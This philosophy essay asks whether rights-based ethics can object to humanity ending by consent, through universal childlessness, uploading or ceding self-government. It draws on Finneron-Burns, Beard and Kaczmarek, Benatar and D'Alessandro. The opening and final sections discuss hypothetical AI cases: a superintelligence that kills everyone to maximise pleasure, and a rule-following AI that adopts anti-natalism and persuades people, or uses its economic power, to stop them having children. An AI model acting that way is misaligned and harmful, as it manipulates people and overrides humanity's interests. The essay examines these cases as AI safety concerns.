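# Human extinction by consent: whether rights-based ethics can object when people agree to humanity's end

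## Rights, consent and the ways to influence a choice

In rights-based ethics, an act is wrong because it violates an individual's claim, however much good it does in total. This is a form of deontology, the family of theories based on duties and permissions rather than results. Ending humanity by killing people, sterilising them or subjugating them against their will would clearly be wrong on this view. It is much less clear whether ending humanity would be wrong if people went along with it by choosing to have no children, accepting an offer to live on as software, or handing their affairs to machines that manage them better. An AI that never violated a right might therefore still be permitted to bring humanity to an end, as long as people accepted it.

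In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D’Alessandro imagines a powerful AI that follows the deontological morality its engineers gave it. Such an AI could come to accept anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. It could reason that every child will suffer serious harms and that no child can consent to them beforehand. On the most popular reading of deontology, the AI would still be forbidden to kill would-be parents to stop them. But it could try to persuade them not to have children, which D’Alessandro considers acceptable on any view, and the people it convinced would wrong nobody by staying childless.

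The question arises for AI in particular because of two proposals in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* about what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than any human. Under "moral rightness", the machine works out what is morally right and does it. Under "moral permissibility", the machine does what humanity would want on fuller reflection, but chooses only among acts that morality permits. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom 2014) discusses Bostrom's own worry about moral rightness. Suppose the true morality is a utilitarianism on which the only permissible act is the one with the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine might then convert all the matter within reach into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, which would kill everyone, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce it. Bostrom would rather reserve the Milky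 Way for people, and he accepts that this preference does not always put morality first. Moral permissibility would not prevent this outcome, because such a utilitarianism permits only one act. A rights-based morality looks much safer under either proposal, because it forbids the killing and permits many other acts. But those acts may include ending humanity in a way that violates nobody's rights, and if people on reflection came to want that, moral permissibility would direct the machine to bring it about.

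### Who can hold a right

The rights that matter here are claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) takes its definition of a claim from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty *to A* to do it. An employer who withholds wages not only makes the world worse but also wrongs a particular employee, who can complain on her own behalf.

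Hohfeld distinguished three other notions from the claim. A privilege is the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on the beach has a privilege to pick it up because she has no duty not to. A power is the ability to change who owes what to whom. A man uses a power when he invites his neighbour into his house, because the neighbour then no longer has a duty to stay out. An immunity is protection from other people's powers. The man has an immunity because nobody else on the street can invite the neighbour in for him.

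Unlike a right, a reason to promote good outcomes is not owed to anyone in particular. It concerns the total good, so benefits to some people can outweigh harm to others. If three deaths are worse than one, a surgeon has a reason to kill a healthy visitor and give the organs to three dying patients. Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints" because they are not part of that total. They limit what anyone may do to increase it, and on his kind of view they hold even when one violation would prevent several others. Few philosophers think they hold without limit. Thomas Nagel, who defends a view of this kind, allows that some evils are great enough to justify murdering an innocent person to prevent them. Other philosophers justify rights by the good that comes from respecting them, and they can object to extinction because of the good that would be lost. So can total utilitarians, who count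 every happy life that never happens as a loss. Someone who relies only on claims can object to extinction only by identifying a person whose claim it would violate.

If extinction violates anyone's rights when the living consent to it, the obvious candidates are the people who would otherwise have been born. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Joel Feinberg (1974) argued that only beings with interests can hold rights. A right-holder must be something that a representative could speak for and that others could benefit for its own sake, which requires it to have wants or aims of some kind. People ought to look after the Taj Mahal, for example, but they do not owe this to the building. Feinberg thought that a species, unlike an individual elephant, also has no interests, so the duty to protect it is owed to the human beings who will come later. Applied to our own species, this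 has the awkward result that humanity as such has no right to survive and, if no human beings come later, nobody is left to whom the living could owe its survival.

Feinberg did believe that future generations have rights against us. This is consistent with denying rights to people who merely *could* exist, because future generations are people who *will* exist. A company that buries leaking waste today can wrong a child born in 2090, but if nobody ever conceives that child, there is no child to wrong. D'Alessandro reads T. M. Scanlon's contractualism similarly. Under Scanlon's test, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. People who will actually live count among those who can reject such principles, but people who never come into existence presumably cannot.

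This is the usual view, but it is not unanimous. Some theorists doubt that even future people hold rights. The debate over the nonidentity problem (whether an act can wrong someone who would not have existed without it) also includes the question of whether moral obligation extends to creating good for merely possible people, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. If it does, the living may have a strong reason to continue the species, but that reason would not give anyone a claim.

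### What consent does, and when it fails

Consent is the use of a power. A surgeon who cuts into someone commits a serious assault unless the patient has agreed. By agreeing, the patient waives a claim, which means she gives it up for this occasion but keeps the right itself, so the next surgeon has to ask again. She also agrees to an act under a particular description, so permission to remove a kidney does not cover removing part of the liver. Because everyone has an immunity against other people's waivers, she can waive only her own claims, and even a million people who consent cannot do so on behalf of one who refuses.

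A "yes" has this effect only if the person is competent to decide, has adequate information, and agrees voluntarily. Bioethicists have worked out these conditions since the 1970s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* surveys them.

A woman of forty agrees to give a kidney to her brother. The surgeon may operate because she is of sound mind, has been told about and understands the pain, the small risk of death and life with one kidney, is under no pressure, and can withdraw at any point before the anaesthetic.

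Suppose that she is feverish when she signs and cannot understand what a kidney is for. Her signature permits nothing. Suppose instead that she is lucid, but the surgeon leaves out the risk of death or describes it in terms she can't understand. She has then agreed to a safer operation than the one she will get. Finally, suppose she is competent and understands everything, but her parents threaten to turn her out of the house unless she signs. Her consent is still invalid, even though the surgeon has threatened no one. Pressure from a third party can therefore invalidate consent, which matters because whoever carries out a decision is often not the one who pressured people into it.

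Some changes to the case are harder to judge. If a stranger offers her a large sum for the kidney, practitioners worry about "undue inducement", an offer so alluring that it clouds her reasoning about the risk. Philosophers who have studied the idea tend to think this happens less often than practitioners fear. Suppose instead that she is sick, and her only alternative to an unpleasant treatment is death. It would be absurd to say she cannot consent to the treatment, so a lack of decent alternatives does not void consent by itself. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest that consent fails when the proposal itself unfairly reduces a person's options. A robber who says "your money or your life" does this, but a doctor who offers a nasty but effective drug does not. Their view seems right as far as it goes, and it shifts attention from how bad the alternatives are to who made them bad.

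Philosophers also disagree about whether valid consent requires a person to understand what they are agreeing to, or only to have a fair chance to understand it. This matters for what L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change what people know or value so deeply that people cannot grasp them before having them. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and becoming software would presumably be another.

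According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for a demanding form of consent tends to rise with the risk, the impact, the controversy over values, and the degree to which the person proposing the act has conflicting interests and no supervisor. By those measures, a choice that ends the species calls for the most demanding form. Yet ordinary practice is much looser about influencing whole populations than about influencing a patient. A doctor who mocked a smoker for stinking would be acting improperly, but many people accept smoking bans that deliberately add to the stigma of smoking, and health campaigns go ahead without anyone's informed consent. If an influence on birth rates took the form of a campaign, it would be held to the looser standard.

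### From information to coercion

Whether a choice is voluntary depends on what moved the person to make it. Here are five kinds of influence, each with an example about having children:

- Information: a clinic tells a couple how fertility declines with age.
- Rational persuasion: a friend argues that they could not give a second child the time they gave the first, and answers their objections honestly.
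- Inducement: a government pays a bonus to anyone who reaches forty without children.
- Manipulation: a grandmother makes her daughter feel guilty for even thinking of another baby.
- Coercion: an employer threatens to sack any worker who becomes pregnant.

Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she ought to be, unless she complies. An inducement adds an option instead of taking one away, but offers are hard to tell from threats when people disagree about what a person was already entitled to. Manipulation is the least settled of the five. Theorists variously describe it as influence that bypasses a person's reason, as trickery, or as a kind of pressure. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives a good argument against defining it as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor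 coercion. Combined with the belief that manipulation is always wrong, that definition would make rational persuasion the only legitimate way to influence anyone, ruling out even charm and paying people to work.

Informing and persuading, the more respectable kinds of influence, are also hard to separate from manipulation. Some evidence suggests that patients more readily choose an operation when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Both statements are true, and a surgeon has to say one of them first. If she picks the order to get the answer she wants, she may be manipulating the patient, even though she gives only true information. D’Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between worrying manipulation and good-faith argument backed by great rhetorical skill and psychological insight. He also describes an influence that fits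 nowhere on the list. Without making an argument, an offer or an explicit threat, an AI lawfully buys up a large share of the resources civilisation runs on and declines to sell them at affordable prices, so that raising children becomes a poor economic prospect.

### Three questions and three endings

In every case of this kind, we need to answer separately whether the influence was permissible, whether the consent was valid, and whether anyone who did not consent has a complaint.

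The kidney case shows why these should be kept separate. If the surgeon explains everything clearly and the woman still misunderstands a crucial risk, he has done nothing wrong in how he influenced her, but on the stricter view her consent is still defective. If her brother promised their mother never to ask for the kidney and then asks, he has broken his word, but her consent is valid if she thinks it over calmly and says yes. Her husband, who did not consent, may hate the idea and may even be right that the family will be worse off. But he has no claim over her kidney, so she did not need a waiver from him. A small child who depends on her care is a harder case, and the last people alive in an ageing world without young workers would be in a position somewhat like that child's.

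What people would consent to also depends on how humanity ends. In the simplest case, births stop and everyone now alive lives out a natural life. People who stay childless are exercising a privilege, since they have no duty to reproduce, and strictly they waive no right. Consent matters here mainly because others may influence the choice. If someone deceives a couple into staying childless, the couple has a complaint against the deceiver.

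Uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind into a computer, and most descriptions of it involve destroying the biological body. Doing that to someone who has not agreed is killing them, so the moral case for it depends entirely on whether the person waived their right not to be killed and understood what the process would produce.

People might also hand over the power to govern themselves, and with it humanity's say over its own future, but go on living and having children, perhaps in great comfort. Many philosophers hold that some rights are inalienable, meaning that their holders cannot permanently give them up even if they want to. The usual example is the right not to become a slave. Even if the adults alive at the time of the transfer could validly give away their own share of this power, children born thirty years later would live under an arrangement they had never agreed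 to. Unlike children who are never conceived, they would exist and could complain.

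## Everyone, or almost everyone, decides to have no children

Suppose every adult on Earth decides, for their own reasons, not to have a child. Nobody argues them into it, pays them or lies to them. Births stop, and a little over a century later the last person dies. Since nobody can be blamed for persuading them, any objection must be to the extinction itself or to what it does to somebody.

### Finneron-Burns's argument

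The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017) that this kind of extinction need not wrong anyone. She begins with four reasons people might have for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
- It would cause existing people pain or death.
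- It would cause psychological trauma.

She then applies Scanlon's test and finds that a person could reject a principle permitting extinction only because of pain, death or psychological trauma.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) identify two restrictions on what Scanlon counts as a reason for rejecting a principle. The reason must be personal, so nobody can reject a principle because following it would make the universe a poorer place. It must also be some individual's own reason, so a thousand people with headaches cannot combine their complaints against one person with a broken leg.

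The loss of civilisation is an impersonal reason. A world without mathematics or string quartets may well be worse, but no individual can complain of that on her own behalf. A cellist can complain that her life's work has lost its point, but that is a psychological harm to an existing person, so it belongs under the heading of trauma.

The unborn need a longer argument, because a happy life is surely good for whoever lives it. Finneron-Burns argues that to reject a principle, a person must point to some burden she would bear if people followed it. If a couple follow a principle that lets them stay childless, their child never exists and so bears no burden. She also agrees with the philosopher Rivka Weinberg that existence is a precondition of having interests, not an interest itself. Her practical worry is that if possible people could object to not being created, and their objections carried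 much weight, nearly everything the living do would be wrong, since even ordinary activities affect who gets conceived.

The remaining harms, pain, death and trauma, explain well why it would be wrong to end humanity with a nuclear war, but they depend entirely on how humanity ends. Finneron-Burns concludes that if a principle allowing extinction had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of existing people, nobody could reasonably reject it and the extinction would not be wrong.

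Two of her cases help show why it matters whether childlessness is involuntary. In one, someone secretly and painlessly sterilises everybody. Nobody is hurt or dies early, and nobody is traumatised as long as the secret holds. But people lose a choice that most of them care about a great deal, and they could reject a principle that let others take it away, whether or not they ever found out. Even someone who had already decided against children has a claim over what strangers do to her body. Everyone therefore has a complaint, even though the population shrinks just as it would if everyone chose to have no children.

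In the other case, parents agree to have children who will be infertile. Their consent is valid but covers only their own claims, and the children will be real people who may want families. Whether the children have a complaint depends partly on how the infertility came about. If the parents altered an embryo that would have become a fertile child, they took something from that child. If they chose an infertile embryo over a fertile one, the nonidentity problem arises again, because the child would not otherwise have existed and so cannot say she would have been better off. She could perhaps still object to a principle that lets people create children who have no say over whether the species continues.

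### Whether the unborn have a claim after all

Beard and Kaczmarek, who work on existential risk at Cambridge, think Finneron-Burns is wrong to count only people's interest in avoiding burdens, because people also have an interest in receiving benefits. They rely on Derek Parfit's last paper, published in 2017 after his death, which argues that coming into existence can be *good for* someone without being *better for* her than never existing. If he is right, the complaint against childlessness can come from a person who exists in the alternative future and is glad to be alive. The living would be ignoring her good if they chose to have no children.

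The best support for the view that a wonderful life can count in favour of creating someone comes from the opposite case. Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to conceive a child whose life will be nothing but agony, because of what that life would be like for the child. If a terrible life counts against creating someone, it seems arbitrary to deny that a wonderful life can count in favour.

Other contractualists argue that it is possible to wrong people without harming them. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone, for example, has still failed to take pedestrians' interests into account. Perhaps people who choose to have no children wrong possible people in the same way. Finneron-Burns replies that even a harmless wrong requires a standpoint, a set of interests that some actual person could have, and that "wanting to exist" cannot be part of one. Pedestrians who were, or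 could have been, on the pavement do have such a standpoint.

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, gives a more careful answer to the argument from the miserable child. She is responding to Jeff McMahan, who thinks extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. She grants him that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that existence can benefit them, but she proposes that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. The miserable child exists in the world where she suffers, so her suffering counts against that world. The happy child who is never conceived loses out only in a world that does not contain her, so her loss does not count. Roberts asks whether a parent could make up for mistreating the child she has by having twenty more happy ones, and hardly anyone would think so.

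That example does not settle the matter, because Beard and Kaczmarek allow that the claims of actual people may take priority over claims to be created, and on that view too the twenty happy children would not excuse the mistreatment. Roberts claims only that her principle is credible and that McMahan cannot assume it is false. Beard and Kaczmarek likewise accept that nothing they say could force an unwilling contractualist to change her mind.

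It may not matter much whether possible people have claims to be created. Suppose they do. McMahan himself, in a passage Roberts quotes, sees a dilemma. If the reason to create a happy person is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is also weaker than many people believe. If it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept. A utilitarian can escape the dilemma by adding up a very large number of weak reasons. Someone using Scanlon's test cannot, because the test compares individual complaints one at a time. The possible child of the last fertile couple on Earth has no stronger claim to be born than the possible third child of a couple in Lyon today. If the couple in Lyon may decline to have the child, so may the last couple, at least as far as the child's claim is concerned.

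### What the living might owe the dead

Past generations cannot be asked for their consent either, but unlike people who are never born, they did exist. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong our forebears, who sacrificed their lives, limbs and livelihoods for the good of posterity, by making those sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument suits rights-based ethics well because the complaint belongs to particular people, and the living cannot waive it for them.

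The argument rests on a case of liver donation. Jeff is dying, through no fault of his own, and a stranger, Michael, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even if he never promised to stay sober. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise that if someone makes a great sacrifice, beyond what duty requires, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

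Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what "realising the benefits" of a sacrifice involves, and that the argument assumes without support that benefits to people not yet conceived exist and matter. She also denied that anyone had betrayed a trust, since trust requires a prior agreement. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would start a college fund for their children, and they put in a new kitchen instead, they would not have betrayed her.

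Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified in doing so, because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own and perhaps too much to ask. They deny that the argument assumes a duty to create happy people. The duty is to the dead, and future people matter to it only because their good lives would make the sacrifices of the dead more worthwhile. They also don't think it odd to speak of benefiting people by causing them to exist. Many people now alive would never have been born if a nuclear war had broken out during the Cold War, yet they are grateful to those who prevented it.

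If the dead can hold claims, this seems to be the best objection so far. But Kaczmarek and Beard limit it heavily. The dead cannot oblige anyone to make a bigger sacrifice than they made themselves, and what they ask must broadly fit the living person's long-term interests and idea of a good life. So someone is probably free to refuse if raising a child would wreck the life she wants, but may not be if she would quite like a child and has no strong reason against having one. On this view, whether universal childlessness wrongs the dead depends on why people choose it, and everyone could have reasons good enough to excuse them.

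### Dying out and being gone

The objections so far require a person whom extinction would wrong, but many people who are horrified by an empty Earth are not thinking of any such person. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the process is. On further-loss views, the absence of human beings afterwards is also bad, however gently it came about.

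Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. Everyone agrees that it gets worse as more people die. When the last person dies, the equivalence theorist thinks the badness levels off, because nobody is left to suffer from humanity's absence, while the further-loss theorist thinks it jumps, perhaps enormously. The two views differ more sharply if everyone simply stops having children. Nobody needs to die prematurely, so an equivalence theorist may see nothing bad in this extinction, while a further-loss theorist may still consider it the worst thing that has ever happened.

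Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held the second opinion. He saw nothing obviously wrong with an individual's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". A total utilitarian can easily explain this by the number of future lives that would be prevented. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population. But Sidgwick's "crime" has no victim in the ordinary sense, and the people committing it would all have agreed to it.

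Some further-loss views are not utilitarian. Hans Jonas thought that humans are the only creatures we know of that can take moral responsibility for their actions, and he derived a duty never to destroy the future possibility of such life. This is a full deontological duty, but it is not owed to anyone, so nobody can waive it. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that this gives us reason to keep it going. He adds that we can cherish something without wanting more instances of it, so his view does not require creating as many people as possible.

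Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, questions that last step. People can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old. Valuing humanity therefore does commit us to creating some new people. She then asks how many new people that requires. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild the population, humanity would not be extinct, yet most people who worry about extinction would take little comfort from that.

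Someone who believes in rights can also accept any of these views. She can think that universal childlessness would be a tragedy, or even that people have a duty to prevent it, and still deny that it would violate anyone's rights. But she cannot say that anyone has a claim to have the tragedy prevented, and she can use it to justify forcing people to have children only if she thinks that duties owed to nobody can override the claims people hold.

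### The people who refuse, and the children

Real populations are never unanimous. Suppose everyone in a small town stops having children except one couple, who have two daughters. The maternity ward has already closed, and the school closes when the older girl is nine. When the girls are grown, they have hardly anyone their own age to marry, work with or talk to.

The couple have a real grievance, but it is hard to see what they could demand. A principle that lets their neighbours stay childless burdens the couple with isolation, but one that required the neighbours to reproduce would burden them with unwanted pregnancies and years of unwanted parenting. The neighbours' objection looks stronger. Beard and Kaczmarek observe that many people think no one should ever have to have children against their will. So holdouts, the people who refuse what nearly everyone else has accepted, have no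 right to demand that others have children.

A couple who want children have a claim that nobody stop them from having any, and may also have some claim to the means of raising them. If the childless majority sold off the schools, let the waterworks decay and spent everything on a comfortable retirement, it would be acting as if nobody had to live in the future, when some people still would. The couple could reasonably reject a principle that permitted this, but not one that merely let the majority retire.

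Children born shortly before births stop, unlike the adults who decide to have no more children, never agreed to belong to the final generation. When a girl who is two at the time of the last birth turns seventy, nobody on Earth will be younger than sixty-eight. Unlike the children in Finneron-Burns's infertile-child case, she can have children herself. The extinction is therefore voluntary throughout only if she and everyone her age also choose childlessness when they grow up.

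That weakens her later complaint that there is nobody to look after her, but does not remove it. If she has a baby at thirty when almost nobody else does, that child cannot replace all the nurses, farmers and electricians she will need in old age, and will grow up with no friends and an impossible number of old people to support. She might gladly have children if a few million others did the same, but decide against it because they will not. Even if everyone chooses freely, the result may be a future she would have voted against.

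### The last generation

David Benatar, the best-known living defender of anti-natalism, accepts that the final people would suffer. According to Torres, he insists that humanity should end only by people declining to reproduce, never by killing, and he thinks the last generation's lives might be so miserable that creating some new people to ease the decline would be justified. He calls this phased extinction. If each generation is smaller than the one before, there are some younger people to do the work until the end, when a few thousand people are left without help instead of several billion.

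That is a great improvement if we add up suffering, but it helps less if we compare complaints one at a time, because each of the last few thousand people faces the same abandoned old age that each of the billions would have faced. The people born during the decline have also been created partly to serve their elders, which is hard to reconcile with anti-natalism. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) also objects that Benatar treats the final population as one uniform block. The hardship would vary with people's access to the essentials of life. Someone with a well-stocked house and a private doctor could do tolerably well for a long time after the public hospitals had closed.

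Apathy and despair may be worse than the material hardship. In his Tanner lectures *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler discusses P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. The infertility need not cut anyone's life short, but Scheffler still finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, because many things people do depend on there being someone afterwards. Cancer research would lose its goal. A novelist who writes partly for readers not yet born would lose those readers. Traditions would have nobody to inherit them, and work for the survival of a people or a nation would be bound to fail.

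James goes further and imagines people losing interest in music, food and even sex. Scheffler is less sure of that and admits that all of this is speculation. He needs only the weaker claim that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, which he calls the afterlife conjecture. Harry Frankfurt, commenting on the lectures, was sceptical and thought that whatever people value for its own sake could remain important. People could presumably still enjoy a good dinner if no generations followed them, but it seems much harder to spend thirty years on a vaccine for a disease that will have no patients.

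Scheffler doubts that people would mind less if they had always known they would be the last. He thinks that people who grew up knowing this might lack confidence from the start in what they did.

His example is of an infertility that nobody chose, and a chosen ending could feel different. Convinced anti-natalists might regard the last birth as an achievement. But most people who decide against having children assume that others will have them, so they are not deciding to end humanity. As in the kidney case, they consent only to what they think they are choosing. A man can freely choose to have no children, discover at fifty that everyone else made the same choice, and find that his life's work has lost its point, which he never agreed to. Finneron-Burns's conclusion therefore does not automatically extend to the case where everyone decides to have no children. She requires that extinction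 have no involuntary bad effects on existing people, and it could have such effects even if all eight billion people made that decision voluntarily.

### Whether care or compensation would be enough

The childless could try to compensate those who lose out. Money alone would do little, because a pension is a claim on other people's future work, and if everybody is over eighty there is hardly any work to buy. Stockpiles of food and medicine would help for a while. Machines that could grow food, run the power supply, lift people out of bed and treat their illnesses would help much more, if they kept working when nobody was fit to repair them.

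Such machines would remove much of the pain and early death that Finneron-Burns counts as grounds for rejection. A principle that allowed everyone to stop having children once reliable care was in place would be far harder to reject than one that allowed it without such care. But care would not give the cancer researcher her patients back, and a machine companion would not replace the grandchild a lonely man had hoped for. Some people would accept the care as a fair exchange, but others would refuse, and compensating them would not amount to getting their consent.

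Jonathan Glover imagined a pill that makes every living person infertile but fully compensates them with the best life they could have. Roberts doubts that people's lives could go better without babies of their own or anyone else's to enjoy, or that wellbeing could come from a pill. But if everyone took the pill knowingly and it worked, the living would have no complaint. Anyone who still objected would have to appeal to the unborn, the dead, or the loss of humanity itself.

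### How many people would have to agree

Voluntary extinction is also much harder to achieve than it sounds. If 99.9 per cent of 8 billion people had no children, 8 million people would still refuse to go along. If their numbers grew by half each generation, which takes a little over three children per woman, the population would return to 8 billion after about 17 generations (1.5¹⁷ ≈ 1,000), or roughly 500 years.

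Even a far smaller group could be enough for humanity to survive. Torres gives estimates of between 150 and 40,000 people for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist. The table uses those figures as starting populations, with the same growth and 30-year generations.

| Holdouts at the start | Share of 8 billion | Generations to reach 8 billion | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.1% | about 17 | about 500 |
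| 40,000 | 0.0005% | about 30 | about 900 |
| 150 | 0.000002% | about 44 | about 1,300 |

This calculation is rough. People who still wanted children might be scattered across the world and never meet, and the early generations would have to keep farms and hospitals running while the economy collapsed. The time needed also depends heavily on the growth rate. At 10 per cent a generation, the 8 million would take more than 2,000 years to return to 8 billion. But humanity would survive without that recovery as long as the population did not shrink.

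The agreement must also last. If a third of each new generation of holdouts joined the childless, the remaining two thirds would be exactly as numerous as their parents' generation, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. The group would die out only if more than a third joined the childless in every generation. If half did so each time, it would still take nearly twenty generations for 8 million people to fall below 40,000. These would be the children of people who wanted families when almost nobody else did, so they would presumably be harder than average to persuade.

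Torres points out that extinction does not require everyone to be childless, because a population whose fertility stays below replacement will eventually disappear. This holds only if no lasting group within the population stays above replacement. Average fertility can be below replacement even when a small community has large families, and after enough generations that community makes up most of the population.

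If 99.9 per cent of people agree to have no children, humanity will become much smaller, but whether it ends will depend on the 8 million who refused and on their descendants, who have not yet been asked. Anyone who wanted to complete the extinction would have good reason to concentrate on these holdouts, first with arguments and then with money, shame or the withdrawal of schools and doctors. Because persuasion would have to succeed with each generation and sterilisation only once, sterilisation would be the most tempting method for a movement that had won over nearly everyone. It is also the method that the holdouts' rights most clearly forbid.

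## An AI that argues people out of having children

In D'Alessandro's case, a rule-following AI comes to accept anti-natalism and argues for it, so there is a persuader to blame, unlike when everyone gives up having children unprompted. Before publishing the argument, he posted a draft, *Is Deontological AI Safe?* (2023), on a forum for AI safety researchers, where several readers proposed ways to avoid the problem.

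An AI could become anti-natalist without anyone designing it to be. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that undermine a moral belief on the grounds that evolution would have given it to us whether or not it was true. They suggest that these arguments, and perhaps other revisionary philosophy, could drastically change an AI's values. The belief that it is good to have children is an obvious target, since people without it would have left few descendants.

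### The argument from harm

A strict deontologist will not kill one innocent person even to save a million. Many contemporary deontologists find that hard to accept and hold a moderate view instead, on which the reasons against harming are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree. On this view nobody may kill one person to save one other, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. D’Alessandro calls this the harm-benefit asymmetry and derives anti-natalism from it in five steps:

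1. Anyone who has a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. To cause someone pain, or help to cause it, is to harm her, and to cause her pleasure is to benefit her.
3. An act that harms someone is wrong unless it does dramatically more good than harm.
4. Nobody can expect that being created will do a child dramatically more good than harm.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

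Benatar's own argument depends on the claim that most human lives are very bad, but this one can rule out creating even happy lives. Suppose a life contains five times as much good as bad, which most people would call a happy life. If harms weigh ten times as much as equal benefits, this argument implies that creating that life is still wrong.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first step. Someone who thinks harming a person means making her worse off than she would otherwise have been will deny the second step, because the child would otherwise not have existed. But on that view, a couple who knowingly conceived a child whose life would be pure agony would not harm her either.

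Optimists about human life deny the fourth step. Even some anti-natalists, such as Häyry and Sukenick in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, find the argument from the poor quality of all life unconvincing. But the fourth step is about how far the good in a life outweighs the bad, so optimists have to show that ordinary lives are overwhelmingly good, not just worth living.

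That leaves the third step, which D'Alessandro considers weakening so that a harm weighs only twice as much as an equal benefit. The five-to-one life then passes easily, but he worries that the theory starts to look like consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. He has a point, because if killing counts only double, the surgeon may kill the healthy visitor after all to save three patients.

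A better reply is that the asymmetry is most plausible when one person bears the harm and another gets the benefit, as in the surgeon's case, whereas in procreation the same person gets both. Parents teach a child to ride a bicycle knowing that she will scrape her knees, and nobody thinks the fun has to be dramatically greater than the scrapes. An anti-natalist can answer that cancer and bereavement are much worse than scraped knees, and that a child can refuse to ride a bicycle but had no chance to refuse being born.

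The third step also has a very odd implication. A woman who drives to the shops slightly changes the timing of other people's conceptions, and therefore which children are born. She has helped to cause every harm in those children's lives and in the lives of their descendants. If she stays at home, she merely allows harm, which many deontologists think is much less serious, so it seems she should do as little as possible for the rest of her life. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill constructed this "paralysis argument" to press deontologists to revise their views. D'Alessandro accepts Charlotte Unruh's reply that when an act raises nobody's prior risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. This reply lets the woman drive to the shops, but it does not refute the anti-natalist argument, which compares harms with benefits and does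 not rely on the difference between doing and allowing harm.

One forum reader objected to the asymmetry on different grounds, suggesting that human rules focus on avoiding harm because people can mostly look after their own interests. An AI exists to help everyone, the reader argued, so its rules should give helping about as much weight as not harming. This may well be right about the AI's own conduct, but in this case the AI is judging what parents do, and the ordinary human rules still apply to parents.

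### The argument from consent

The second route to anti-natalism, which D'Alessandro attributes to Seana Shiffrin, Gerald Harrison and Asheel Singh, rests on consent and doesn't weigh harms against benefits. It holds that imposing serious harm on someone without her consent is impermissible, that procreation imposes serious harms on a child, and that the child cannot consent beforehand. People who never exist have no rights, so staying childless violates no one's rights. The argument is awkward for anyone who hoped that rights would protect humanity, because it uses a right to object to humanity's continuation.

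The usual reply is that parents cannot seek a child's consent before the child exists, so they have not overridden anyone's will or failed to ask someone they could have asked. That is true, but it does not fully answer the argument. The company that buried the leaking waste wrongs the child born in 2090, even though nobody could have asked her either.

When someone cannot consent to an act, people usually look at what the act is for. A surgeon may cut open an unconscious stranger to save her life, but not to improve her singing voice, even if she would be pleased when she woke. Creating a child looks more like the second operation, since nobody was in danger beforehand. But the surgeon could have left the stranger as she was, with her own body and her own plans for it. Parents don't have that option, because the child doesn't exist until they create her.

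Most people are also glad to have been born. Being glad afterwards is not consent, but it is hard to see why a claim should prohibit all procreation when nearly everyone who held it would waive it. The argument is strongest for the minority who wish they had never been born, because parents can't tell in advance whether their child will be one of them. Häyry and Sukenick call the lack-of-consent argument "complicated" and base their own case on something else.

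The AI could be dangerous even if it were wrong about all of this. D’Alessandro suspects that if most people discovered that their favourite moral theory condoned extinction, they would take this as strong evidence against the theory. He does not think we can rely on an AI to do the same.

### Why it would talk and not sterilise

Even if an AI believes that every birth is a serious wrong, most deontologists would say that it is not obliged to prevent births by whatever means it can, because they take the rules to be agent-relative. Each agent must not kill innocent people herself, but she has no general licence to minimise killing, so she may not kill one person to stop someone else killing five. An AI under rules of this kind may not kill or sterilise would-be parents, even if it is sure that they are about to do wrong.

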